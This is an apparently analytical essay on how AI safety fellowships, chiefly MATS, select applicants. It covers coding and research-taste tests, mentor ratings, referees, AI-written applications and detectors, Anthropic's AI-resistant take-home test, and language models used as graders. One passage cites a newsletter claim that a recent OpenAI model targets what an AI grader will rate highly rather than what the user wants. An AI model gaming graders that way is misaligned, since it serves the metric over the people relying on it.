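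A simpler check is to compare fellows whose applications were otherwise similar. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* did this by adjusting for education, technical background and, for the later two cohorts, central reviewers' scores. Fellows with higher coding scores still had little or no advantage in mentor evaluations. This is evidence against the coding test, because comparing similar fellows should remove much of the distortion from selection. It can't remove all of it, since mentors also relied on information the analysis left out, such as interviews and stream applications.

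### What the ratings measure

Mentors rated fellows on skill in their research area, how well they carried out research, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with MATS's mission. The overall rating was the average of these four scores, so half of it concerned qualities that a coding test isn't designed to measure.

Coding scores correlated most consistently with the mission ratings, and the correlation was negative in every cohort (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). The combined correlation was about −0.25, with a range of −0.38 to −0.11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentors may have accepted some excellent programmers who cared less about AI safety, which would make the correlation misleading. But the coding test should have been better at predicting how well fellows carried out research, and its combined correlation with that was about −0.07.

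The four ratings may also be less distinct than they look. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in them, compared with about 25% if they were unrelated. A share of 60% to 69% implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

One explanation is a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every rating. A mentor who enjoys working with someone may rate them higher on research execution as well as commitment. Some fellows may also be better at everything. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the ratings, because the mentors who gave them supervised the fellows and had usually chosen them.

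Coding scores could also predict performance within each mentor's stream but not across the whole cohort, if the most demanding mentors pick the best programmers and then give all their fellows lower marks. Comparing fellows who had the same mentor would help, but with about two fellows per mentor, each comparison would be very noisy.

Other measures of success don't agree well with mentors' ratings. Reviewers graded the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts) and almost not at all with whether the fellow later published. A selection method that predicts one of these outcomes well could therefore look useless when judged by another.

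MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports an average mentor rating of 7.20 out of 10 for cohort 6, and 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for the next three. Ratings therefore did not rise steadily over these four cohorts, though earlier cohorts may have had lower ratings. Whether MATS fellows have been getting better is disputed, and one of MATS's leaders had said in a discussion titled *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that mentor ratings had consistently increased.

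Cohort 9 looked somewhat better than the others. Its mentors gave 40% of fellows an average of at least 8, compared with about 26% in the previous three cohorts combined. The analysis gives this difference little weight and reports no visible improvement from the partly central review that MATS had introduced. A difference this large would be fairly unusual by chance, but cohort 9's overall rating may have been calculated slightly differently, and mentors may have become more generous.

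### How much a whole application predicts

When MATS combined coding scores with the other available application information in a single statistical model, the model accounted for 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. The summary gives this as "at most ~25%", but the figures for cohorts 8 and 9 are higher.

Even so, the real predictive value was probably lower than 34% and 26%. The model was tested on the same 55 to 67 fellows it was fitted to, and with enough predictors, some will always match the ratings by chance. It seems to have used five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for each of the other two. Nine predictors unrelated to the ratings would still account for about 14% of the variation among 67 people and 17% among 55. After a standard adjustment for this, the figures fall to about 24% for cohort 8 and 12% for cohort 9, and nothing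 remains for cohort 7.

The analysis concludes that selection from applications is fundamentally noisy. This is true, but 24% and 12% correspond to correlations of about 0.49 and 0.34. These are respectable by the standards of hiring research, where structured interviews average 0.42. The MATS figures also come from people who had already passed a demanding selection process, which usually makes prediction harder.

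A bigger worry is that the automated score used in summer 2026 may not do as well. In *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, MATS tested a simplified version on older applications. That version accounted for about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings, compared with about 17% for the central review in cohort 9. The comparison is unfair to the new score because the simplified version left out much of the grading, but MATS would have learned a lot by running the full version on past applicants before using it to reject more than a thousand new ones.

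### Research taste and the five-hour test

MATS also tried to measure research taste directly. Many empirical streams asked applicants to take a test in which they assessed an imaginary research project, and 393 people did. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports how many of them a stream later ranked:

| Result on the taste test | People | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
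| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |

MATS put the other 24 people in a separate group for misusing AI. Over the whole group, the test had an AUC of 0.63 for ranking, about the same as the main application score. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so different people did well on each. A programme that used both should therefore agree with its mentors more often than one that used either one alone. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the taste test raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though this could have been chance.

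This is encouraging for applicants without papers, because the test lets them show judgement that their CV can't. But mentors may have ranked people highly partly because they had done well on the test. If so, the table shows that mentors trusted the test, which is weaker evidence than if they had ranked people without seeing the results. Nobody yet knows whether people who do well on the test choose better research questions.

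The five-hour engineering take-home test offers a more independent comparison because it came from a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI rather than from MATS. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares 87 people's results on the test with their earlier scores. The results had a correlation of 0.05 with MATS's main score and 0.15 with CodeSignal, and both 95% ranges included zero.

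The low figure for the main score isn't surprising, because half of that score measures research skills while the take-home tests engineering, and the 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection. CodeSignal's result is more disappointing because it and the take-home both involve writing code. But its range extended to 0.36, so a moderate relationship among these people is quite possible, and it could be stronger among all applicants.

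### Referees and earlier papers

Mentors in summer 2026 were far more likely to rank applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* checks whether fellows with such a referee performed better in cohort 9. The 32 who had one averaged a rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. The difference is small enough to be chance, and knowing about the referee added nothing to what the central reviewers' scores already predicted.

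The pattern was the opposite for referees in academic AI or machine learning. The 40 fellows who had one averaged 7.18, about half a point lower than the rest, although applicants with such referees were somewhat more likely to be ranked in summer 2026. The figures record only what kind of referee someone had, not what the referee wrote, so they give little support to the hiring managers who distrusted professors' letters. A good academic background may also have helped some people get in despite weaknesses elsewhere, as a high coding score could have.

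Applicants' earlier papers were a more consistent predictor. In cohorts 8 and 9, central reviewers scored each applicant's publication record. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, this score contributed more than anything else in the application to predicting who would publish after the programme. The full models had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 across four cohorts.

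Those AUCs are probably too high. One cohort's model used only 21 people, ten of whom had published, and with that many predictors it could fit so few people well by chance. Fellows from cohort 9 had only about six months to publish, and 13 of 87 did. Publication in that time partly measures how quickly a project reached a finished paper, which favors fellows who arrived with one nearly complete.

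The analysis recommends keeping the publication score. That seems reasonable if MATS uses the score to recognise applicants who have published, but less so if it heavily penalises those who have never had the chance. The data can't show how much potential these applicants have unless MATS admits enough of them and gives them time to publish.

### What happened to people the screen rejected

Because Neel Nanda runs a separate admissions process, MATS has data it would normally lack on people who failed its application screen. In summer 2026, 23 of his trainees also went through MATS's regular application. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of them failed the screen, but a mentor still ranked eight of those 14 (57%). Mentors ranked five of the nine who passed (56%), almost the same share.

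Nanda's process may account for most or all of the eight. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes the rankings mostly to it, and he may have chosen people he already liked. But his process includes watching trainees do research, so his choices would still be evidence that the screen undervalued some of them. The evidence is weak because there were only 14 people and they had already impressed him once. According to the analysis, the screen correctly identified them as below its standard, which is true but does not show whether the standard was right.

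MATS also advanced 14 applicants because of very high CodeSignal scores, although their main scores were too low to get them through. Mentors ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached the mentors, which is promising but could be luck. The analysis concludes that the exception clearly added value, but it compares these 14 with the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally, none of whom were ranked. That group's average main score was 0.06 out of 4, compared with 2.55 for the strong coders. Scores that low suggest missing information or applicants who got in through another track.

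Mentors ranked none of the other 892 empirical applicants whom the second stage rejected, but this can't show that the screen was right, since almost none of them had a chance to impress a mentor. The recommendation to reject roughly the bottom third of those who reach the mentors has the same problem. Mentors rarely ranked these people, so a stricter cut-off would save reading time and change few decisions, but MATS would not learn from it whether mentors had been right about them.

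For cohorts 7 to 9, MATS had 3,628 completed applications but mentors' ratings for only 275 fellows, so all of the analysis's findings about performance come from those 275. A similar gap has been a problem in research on the GRE, the graduate school admissions test. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* argues that studies at very selective universities show only that other things matter among students with strong reasoning skills. They can't show how students with much lower scores would have done, because hardly any were enrolled.

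A programme at Vanderbilt University for students from underrepresented groups avoided this problem by collecting GRE scores without using them for admission. Its students' scores covered the full range of percentiles, starting from the 1st. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) still found no association between the scores and success in the PhD. That is much stronger evidence against a test than a similar result from students the university had chosen partly for their scores.

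MATS could do the same with its coding test without awarding any places by lottery. For one cohort, it could give every applicant the test, hide the results from mentors, and compare the results with fellows' later performance. If the true correlation were 0.25, MATS would have about a four in five chance of detecting it with a cohort of 120 fellows. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take several cohorts, but a test that weak might not be worth several hours of each applicant's time.

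For winter 2027, MATS kept a three-to-five-hour coding assessment and assessments of research taste. It also gives applicants a 20-minute reasoning test covering numbers, probability and spatial problems. Keeping a coding test is defensible because someone who can't program would struggle in most empirical streams, and the data don't show that programming ability is unimportant. But the data do suggest that MATS shouldn't prefer one good programmer to another because of a slightly higher score.

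MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply, and some eventually get in. MATS could easily compare their ratings with those of people admitted on the first attempt. If the reapplicants did just as well, MATS would have to find out whether they had improved in the meantime or had been good enough all along.

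## What does a work sample prove when AI can do the work?

A work sample separates strong applicants from weak ones only if the strong ones can do good work with less effort, as in Spence's model. AI assistance reduces the effort for everyone, and it often gives the most help to people who couldn't have done the work alone.

Suppose 10% of applicants would succeed as researchers. Without AI, 80% of them pass a set task, along with 20% of the others, so about 31% of those who pass would succeed. If AI raises the pass rates to 95% and 85%, that share falls to 11%, barely above the 10% expected from choosing at random. The evaluator could set a harder task that AI can't do alone. If 40% of the strong applicants and 5% of the others passed it, 47% of those who passed would succeed, but the evaluator would turn away 60% of the strong applicants.

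AI assistance can also make work samples fairer. Some of the effort a project used to take had little to do with research ability. If a good researcher with a full-time job can now finish a project in a weekend instead of two months of evenings, finishing one depends less on having free time.

### Anthropic's take-home test

Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test for hiring performance engineers at Anthropic, who make programs run faster on specialised AI chips. In late 2023, Anthropic was about to use many more of these chips and didn't have enough performance engineers. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter and got more promising ones than the usual interviews could handle, so he spent two weeks designing the four-hour test.

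Candidates received a slow program for an imaginary chip, which Hume had simulated in software, and had to make the program finish in as few clock cycles as possible. The chip could do many operations at once, but the program did them one at a time. Even strong candidates ran out of time with improvements still left to make. The problem didn't require any knowledge of deep learning. Anthropic usually asks people not to use AI in take-homes, but Hume allowed it because engineers would use it on the job.

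About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. Several of the best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with little experience on their résumés. The top scorer from the Twitter group soon worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. These are good signs, but Hume is judging his own test and doesn't report how closely scores matched later performance.

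By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher if they had given the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An early version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate's four-hour result. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test there. He also cut the time to two hours, because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which was delaying hiring by weeks.

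The second version of the test stayed in use for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped at an apparent limit on how fast the chip could move data. Most people stopped there too. When Hume told the model what score was possible, it found a way past the limit. After two hours it had matched the best two-hour result by any candidate, and that candidate had relied heavily on Claude 4.

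Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI, but he thought a ban would be hard to enforce and would make the test less like the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude could alone. But candidates usually spent half of the two hours reading the problem, and Hume worried that they would always be a step behind the model and that their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

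Hume first tried a harder problem from his own work, about rearranging data in a chip's memory. Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to reason, and he thought its training data probably contained many similar problems. He then wrote puzzles that use a tiny, unusual instruction set, inspired by a series of programming games. Opus 4.5 failed the first one, and his colleagues confirmed that people could still beat it on the full set of puzzles. Candidates get no debugging tools and must decide whether building some is worth the time.

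The puzzles are less like the job than the original test was. Hume regretted this, writing that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Anthropic's performance engineers now do more difficult debugging, systems design and checking of Claude's code, which are hard to grade objectively in two hours. Early scores on the puzzles matched the quality of candidates' past work, but the original test had been especially useful for people without much past work to show.

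When Anthropic published the original take-home in January 2026, the fastest human solution, written without a time limit, was still well ahead of Claude's. AI systems have since improved a lot. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which explains a public leaderboard for the task, lists a result of 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5. The table compares this with the results Hume reported.

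| Model | Working time | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved setup | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

The 999 comes from a single run, and Hume didn't publish the fastest human score, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten the best human. The replacement puzzles only had to be too hard for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

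Hume could see when a model overtook his candidates because his test was scored in clock cycles. A fellowship that asks for a short safety experiment has no such score, so its graders may rank write-ups for months without noticing that they are mostly comparing the work of language models.

### What happened to written applications

Writing a good application used to take effort too. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs with a price and a short proposal. They compared applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT, using 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the particular job, for example whether the writer had understood the task. The platform also recorded how long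 each person took to apply after opening the job post.

Before ChatGPT, for jobs that paid $30 to $250, writing a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Workers who wrote tailored proposals had generally put in more effort and were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers put much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63.

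Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are weaker evidence than the observed change in what tailoring predicted, because the simulation assumes that proposals carry no information and infers ability from workers' bids and effort.

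It is hard to know how far this applies to AI safety. Before ChatGPT, the average freelancer's proposal had 89 words and took about a minute and a half. A fellowship application can take many hours and describes past work that an evaluator can check. The short answers about motivation and fit are the parts most like a freelancer's proposal, so they have probably lost the most value.

Many fellowship applicants seem to use AI to write their answers. MATS ran text from its summer 2026 applications through Pangram, an AI detector. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyse, or 37%, had at least one answer that Pangram rated as almost certainly AI-generated. The share was about 51% for answers to the technical governance questions, 33% to 38% for empirical research, and only 7% to 12% for writing samples, which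 people may have written earlier for another purpose.

The widest comparison of outcomes covers one answer, in which 1,977 applicants explained their top three choices. Mentors later ranked 9.7% of the applicants whose answer the detector rated as human-written and 5.1% of those whose answer it rated as AI-written. The gap is too large to put down to chance, but it doesn't show that using AI hurt anyone's application, because weaker applicants may have been more likely to use it. Reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked it down. Across the whole application, the detector's ratings only weakly predicted who was ranked (AUC 0.57).

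### How reliable are the detectors?

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on passages of under 50 words and on text that other software had altered to sound human. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder test for the detectors available in June 2026. It took 495 passages that well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. It also had three leading models write new passages, first by imitating a particular author after seeing five examples of the author's work, and then from a simple prompt on the same topic.

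| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged as AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI text missed, simple prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI text missed, imitating an author | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

An applicant could do the same with five of their own old essays. All three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing, which is the closest of the three genres to a research proposal.

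False accusations look like a smaller problem. The detector wrongly flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. Even at that rate, it would have wrongly flagged only about 30 of the roughly 5,000 answers MATS analysed, far too few to explain 772 flagged applicants. But Epoch AI's passages came from accomplished authors writing before ChatGPT existed, and MATS warns that the detector may flag non-native English speakers who used AI only to edit their own text. Someone who thought hard about a question and asked a model to fix the grammar can be flagged along with someone who pasted the question into a model.

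### Ban it, allow it or ask about it

For winter 2027, MATS bans applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular form or test allows it. It checks for AI use and may disqualify applicants for it. Under Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), applicants should write the first draft of their application themselves and may then use Claude to improve it. They may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but they may not use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says otherwise. Google DeepMind's safety team expects candidates to use coding agents in engineering interviews, and Neel Nanda recommends using AI for almost every part of his research task.

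Someone who applies to all of these programmes has to follow a different rule for each, and could break one by accident.

Funders and mentors in other fields mostly allow applicants to use AI but hold them responsible for the result. *Guidelines for the use of AI tools* (2026), from the Research School at Ruhr University Bochum, permits AI in funding applications on that basis. Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences lets applicants use AI to assist with an application but not as its primary source. The *AI and LLM Usage Policy* of TARDIS, an open-source astronomy project, requires contributors to disclose AI use and disqualifies those who can't explain their AI-generated code.

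A ban on AI in an unsupervised test works only if the programme can catch people who break it. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI in its research taste test scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 55 people in the top group (64.4). Mentors ranked only three of the 24, so the flag counted against them. But a cheat whom MATS missed would probably have landed in the top group. If MATS caught three-quarters of the cheats, it missed eight, who could make up about a seventh of that group.

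If a programme allows AI, graders need to know what the model can do without the applicant. Hume learned this by running each new model on his test. A fellowship could likewise give its task to two or three current models before each round and award marks mainly for what the models missed. This takes little effort, though someone would have to repeat it whenever a better model came out.

Live questioning checks whether the applicant understands the work. An interviewer might ask why Ivan compared his classifier with one that was given only the words, or what he would have concluded if both had scored 71%. At 20 minutes each, questioning a shortlist of 100 takes about 33 hours. The interviewer can ask questions that AI could answer, because they can see that the candidate has no help. Hume still uses an interview question from 2023 even though Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude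 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. But explaining a good idea is easier than having one, so an applicant who has carefully studied a model's experiment may defend it well.

Longer trials make this harder to hide, because colleagues see which suggestions a person accepts from a model and what happens next. People also still have more to add on longer tasks than on short ones. Hume made this argument in January, and a test published in November supports it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. But a programme still needs a quicker way to decide who gets a trial.

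Galdin and Silbert's results suggest that references and reputation could be a poor substitute for work samples, although many evaluators will be tempted to rely on them more because AI can't easily produce them. In their model, everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal, including reviews from past clients, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. A reference from a safety researcher who supervised someone for three months is much better evidence than a star rating, but a programme that stops trusting work samples has little else to judge candidates by if they have no such reference. Questioning shortlisted candidates live about their samples seems the best use of limited time, since it preserves some of the samples' value and takes much less time than a trial.

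### Models that grade applicants

Evaluators use language models too. Anthropic uses Claude to write interview questions and find possible candidates, but says it doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions. MATS relied more on its model in summer 2026, when automated grading largely decided which empirical applicants the mentors would see.

The model also advised each stream on whether to advance or reject its applicants. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares this advice with what 46 streams decided. There were 9,143 pairs of an applicant and a stream:

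| Model's advice | Pairs | Ranked by the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 2.1% |
| Reject (lean or strong) | 803 | 0.7% |

MATS calls the model's rejections highly accurate and notes that the model recommended 97.7% of the applicants whom streams later ranked. Both statements are true, but they make the model look better than a comparison with chance does. The model recommended advancing 91% of all pairs, so random recommendations at the same rate would have included about 91% of the ranked applicants. Streams ranked so few people that random rejections would have been right 97% of the time.

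The difference between "strong" and "lean" is more informative, but mentors saw the advice before they decided, so it may have influenced them. The advice worked badly for some mentors. One stream ranked three of the 11 applicants the model had advised it to reject, compared with 22 of the 152 it had recommended. All these applicants had passed an earlier screening, so we can't tell from these figures how many good people that screening removed.

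The MATS data don't show an overall preference by the AI grader for AI-written text. Empirical applicants averaged 1.47 if their explanation of their choices looked AI-written and 1.69 if it looked human. But the score depended mostly on applicants' skills and experience, so it is a poor test of whether the grader liked the prose. Applicants can still use a model to tailor their work to the grader. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the newest OpenAI model seems very good at targeting what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wants.

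### Can a model judge a research proposal?

Judging whether a research idea is worth four months is much harder than checking whether a CV mentions Python. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on this judgment in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical safety projects and paid ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

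The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, who was very confident after the discussion, scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Most of the other 18 models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

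With 92 pairs, the 60% could easily be off by ten points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On those pairs, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Models improved by 17 points when Baig and colleagues hid the question.

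Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI has therefore not reliably improved models' agreement with safety researchers about which proposals are good, though Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the human researchers. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the test was too limited for both groups, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote short answers without searching the web.

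The human results should worry evaluators too, because the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 23% to different expectations about how the techniques or future AI systems would behave. Averaging two people's scores didn't help, but discussing the proposals and counting only high-confidence judgments raised agreement to 68%. All the proposals came from the same model, so they were probably more alike than real applications are. Even so, a fellowship that has one person spend ten minutes on each research proposal should expect many of its close decisions to depend on who that reader is.

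In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also generated 40 proposals with AI, picked the best two, lightly edited them and entered them in the selection of projects for Anthropic's fellows without saying that AI had written them. The competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. One AI proposal came last and the other ranked 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written either. An applicant with no research experience could therefore submit a proposal that looks about as good as a professional's. However, they would still need to pick it out from the other 39, and Baig and colleagues used three people who knew the field to do that.

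### What is still worth testing?

Models are already very good at some of what people mean by research taste. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and learned from the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments for the models, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Across eight tasks, the best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's work cost about a thirtieth as much.

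TasteVal's tasks have results that anyone can score, while TASTE only measures whether a model agrees with people, who may be wrong. Despite this difference, the two suggest that a fellowship learns less than it used to from asking applicants to design an experiment for a given question. It could learn more by asking them which question is worth the time and whether to believe an AI agent's answer.

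The second of these is easier to test. A programme could give candidates ten write-ups of experiments done by AI agents, with a serious fault planted in five of them. One might have the same flaw as Ruth's essay, where looking for the word "not" worked almost as well as the classifier. Candidates could use any model they liked, so the programme would first remove the faults that current models find by themselves. It would also deduct marks for doubting sound experiments, since someone who doubted all ten would find every fault. An interviewer could then ask candidates what they would do next.

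This test has a correct answer, which makes grading quick, but the faults that models miss will become rarer and stranger. The test could end up like Hume's puzzles, hard for AI but not much like the job. Choosing a research question is close to what researchers do, but the answers are hard to grade, and the experts in TASTE barely agreed before they talked. Two readers who each spent ten minutes on each of 400 proposals, including discussion, would need about 133 hours between them. A programme with less time could ask only its shortlisted candidates to choose a question, and have two people discuss each answer.

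## Which capable researchers are missed, and what has been tried to find them?

AI safety programmes probably reject many people who would have done good research, but hardly anyone tries to count them. Programmes notice a struggling fellow, who takes up a mentor's time every week, but they lose track of the applicants they reject.

A programme could at least look up what the people it rejected did next. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008), in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, did this for a European biology fellowship, collecting the publications and citations of 538 people it had rejected in 1998 and the 130 it had accepted. MATS could do the same for the 2,077 summer 2026 applicants who didn't get an offer. Checking a random 300 of them two years later would take about 100 hours at 20 minutes each. If 15 of the 300 were doing good safety research,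 the total among all 2,077 would be about 100, probably between 60 and 170. The estimate would still miss people who gave up after the rejection, and some of the 100 might have become good only afterwards.

Evaluators can miss capable people because few readers understand their work, their record is in another field, they lack contacts or free time, or they are better at choosing problems than at running experiments.

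### Work that few evaluators can judge

Open Philanthropy had several advisers and outside professors assess MIRI's papers, and still wasn't sure of its verdict. An unknown theorist can't expect nearly as many people to assess their work.

Averaging reviewers' scores puts unusual ideas at a disadvantage. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that science funders typically average scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Suppose five reviewers each give a safe proposal 7 out of 10, and give an unusual one 10, 10, 5, 4 and 3. The unusual proposal loses with an average of 6.4, even though two reviewers gave it the top score.

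In a fellowship, a theorist also needs a willing mentor. In a discussion of MATS prompted by Ryan Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders*, a newcomer without a PhD or coding skills said it was incredibly difficult to find a mentor who wanted a fellow simply to think about intelligence, because most mentors seemed to want to test specific hypotheses. A mentor in the same discussion had spent three months thinking about AI safety during a 2017 internship. The mentor had produced only a few blog posts, but believed the internship had led to deeper thinking later, and for a recent cohort had chosen people who would be happy to do the same.

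Another commenter accused MATS of removing almost all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that this meant two people, both of whom he thought did important research, and that a committee of experts and feedback from past fellows had informed the decision. The commenter confirmed that these were the two and admitted not knowing the details. Even in a programme with more than 50 mentors, losing two can shut out most people who want to study a theoretical question if only a handful of mentors work on it.

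### Experience from another field

In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and to seven people who led organisations or helped them find staff. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy, described the move as their most complicated career change.

One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included a work trial and two work tests totalling eight hours, more than this person would have expected for a more senior job elsewhere. Someone else was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. Nine candidates didn't know which evidence mattered to employers, and three organisations admitted difficulty assessing credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described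 questions about values that favoured candidates who already knew the community, for instance because they had attended its events.

Employers can also hold mistaken beliefs about other professions. Several people told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. But the specialist's work had often involved tackling completely new problems without enough information, as much AI safety work does.

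A strong career in one field doesn't guarantee good work in another. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

The interviews explain how employers might miss capable people, but not how often they do. Most of the career changers came forward after an earlier article about the problem, so people who had found the move easy were probably less likely to take part. Many of the examples also concern management and operations jobs, where years of experience transfer more easily than in research. Seven of the career changers had come to feel that continuing was unsustainable.

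### No contacts and no free time

Applicants with a referee in AI safety are much more likely to reach a MATS mentor's shortlist, but it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the contact and how much from ability. A rough comparison comes from the European Research Council, which asks its grant winners whether they would host young researchers from countries with little funding. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, 58 of the visitors later applied for the council's grants and succeeded about as often as applicants from their host institutions. The visits may have helped them, or the hosts may have picked people who were already strong. Either way, countries that normally win few of these grants had capable researchers.

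Judging mainly the person may also be less fair than judging mainly the proposal. When reviewers at Canada's health research funder focused on the scientist's leadership, productivity and vision, they funded 13.9% of men's applications and 9.2% of women's. The success rates were similar for both when reviewers focused on the proposed research. AI safety funders often judge the person because a newcomer's plans are likely to change, so they may run the same risk.

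Some of the career changers found that forms advertised as taking half an hour contained several essay questions. Others pointed out that in-person work tests lasting several days require travel, time off and sometimes a visa. Three could afford the career change themselves but knew people who couldn't.

### Choosing problems well

Of the capable researchers who are missed, those who are good at choosing research questions are the group with the least evidence, because almost nobody measures this skill in newcomers. The closest measure is MATS's research taste test, whose results had almost no correlation with the main application score. A programme that screens on the main score will therefore reject many people who would do well on the taste test, though nobody knows whether high scorers on that test would choose better questions in practice.

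Fellowships can also discourage people from using this strength. The mentor who had spent 2017 thinking took only a quick look around a recent MATS poster session, but judged that a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow investigations. Deep work is hard to finish in three months. But when fellows look for a job, visible results help them most, even if their mentor would rather they thought for longer.

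Kidd said many technical mentors believe people can learn research taste on the job. If so, a fellowship loses little by selecting for execution first. He also expected mentors to put more weight on strategic knowledge as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

### Do visible measures attract the wrong applicants?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Kidd's main critic in the discussion thought this was happening to MATS. The critic is an experienced grantmaker who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong.

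Kidd had argued that the field could grow quickly without losing quality, because grantmakers and later-stage programmes could keep their standards high. The critic replied that some of the people they turned away would stay, feel entitled to the field's money and status, and learn to look like whatever evaluators wanted. This would make every source of evidence less reliable, and in the worst case, organised groups would try to weaken the field's judgement to get in. The critic compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

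The critic also thought MATS was putting more emphasis on machine learning skill and less on strategic judgement. The employers with the most money want machine learning researchers, and jobs for these researchers attract the most applicants. A programme that judges itself by job placements will look successful if it supplies these employers with researchers.

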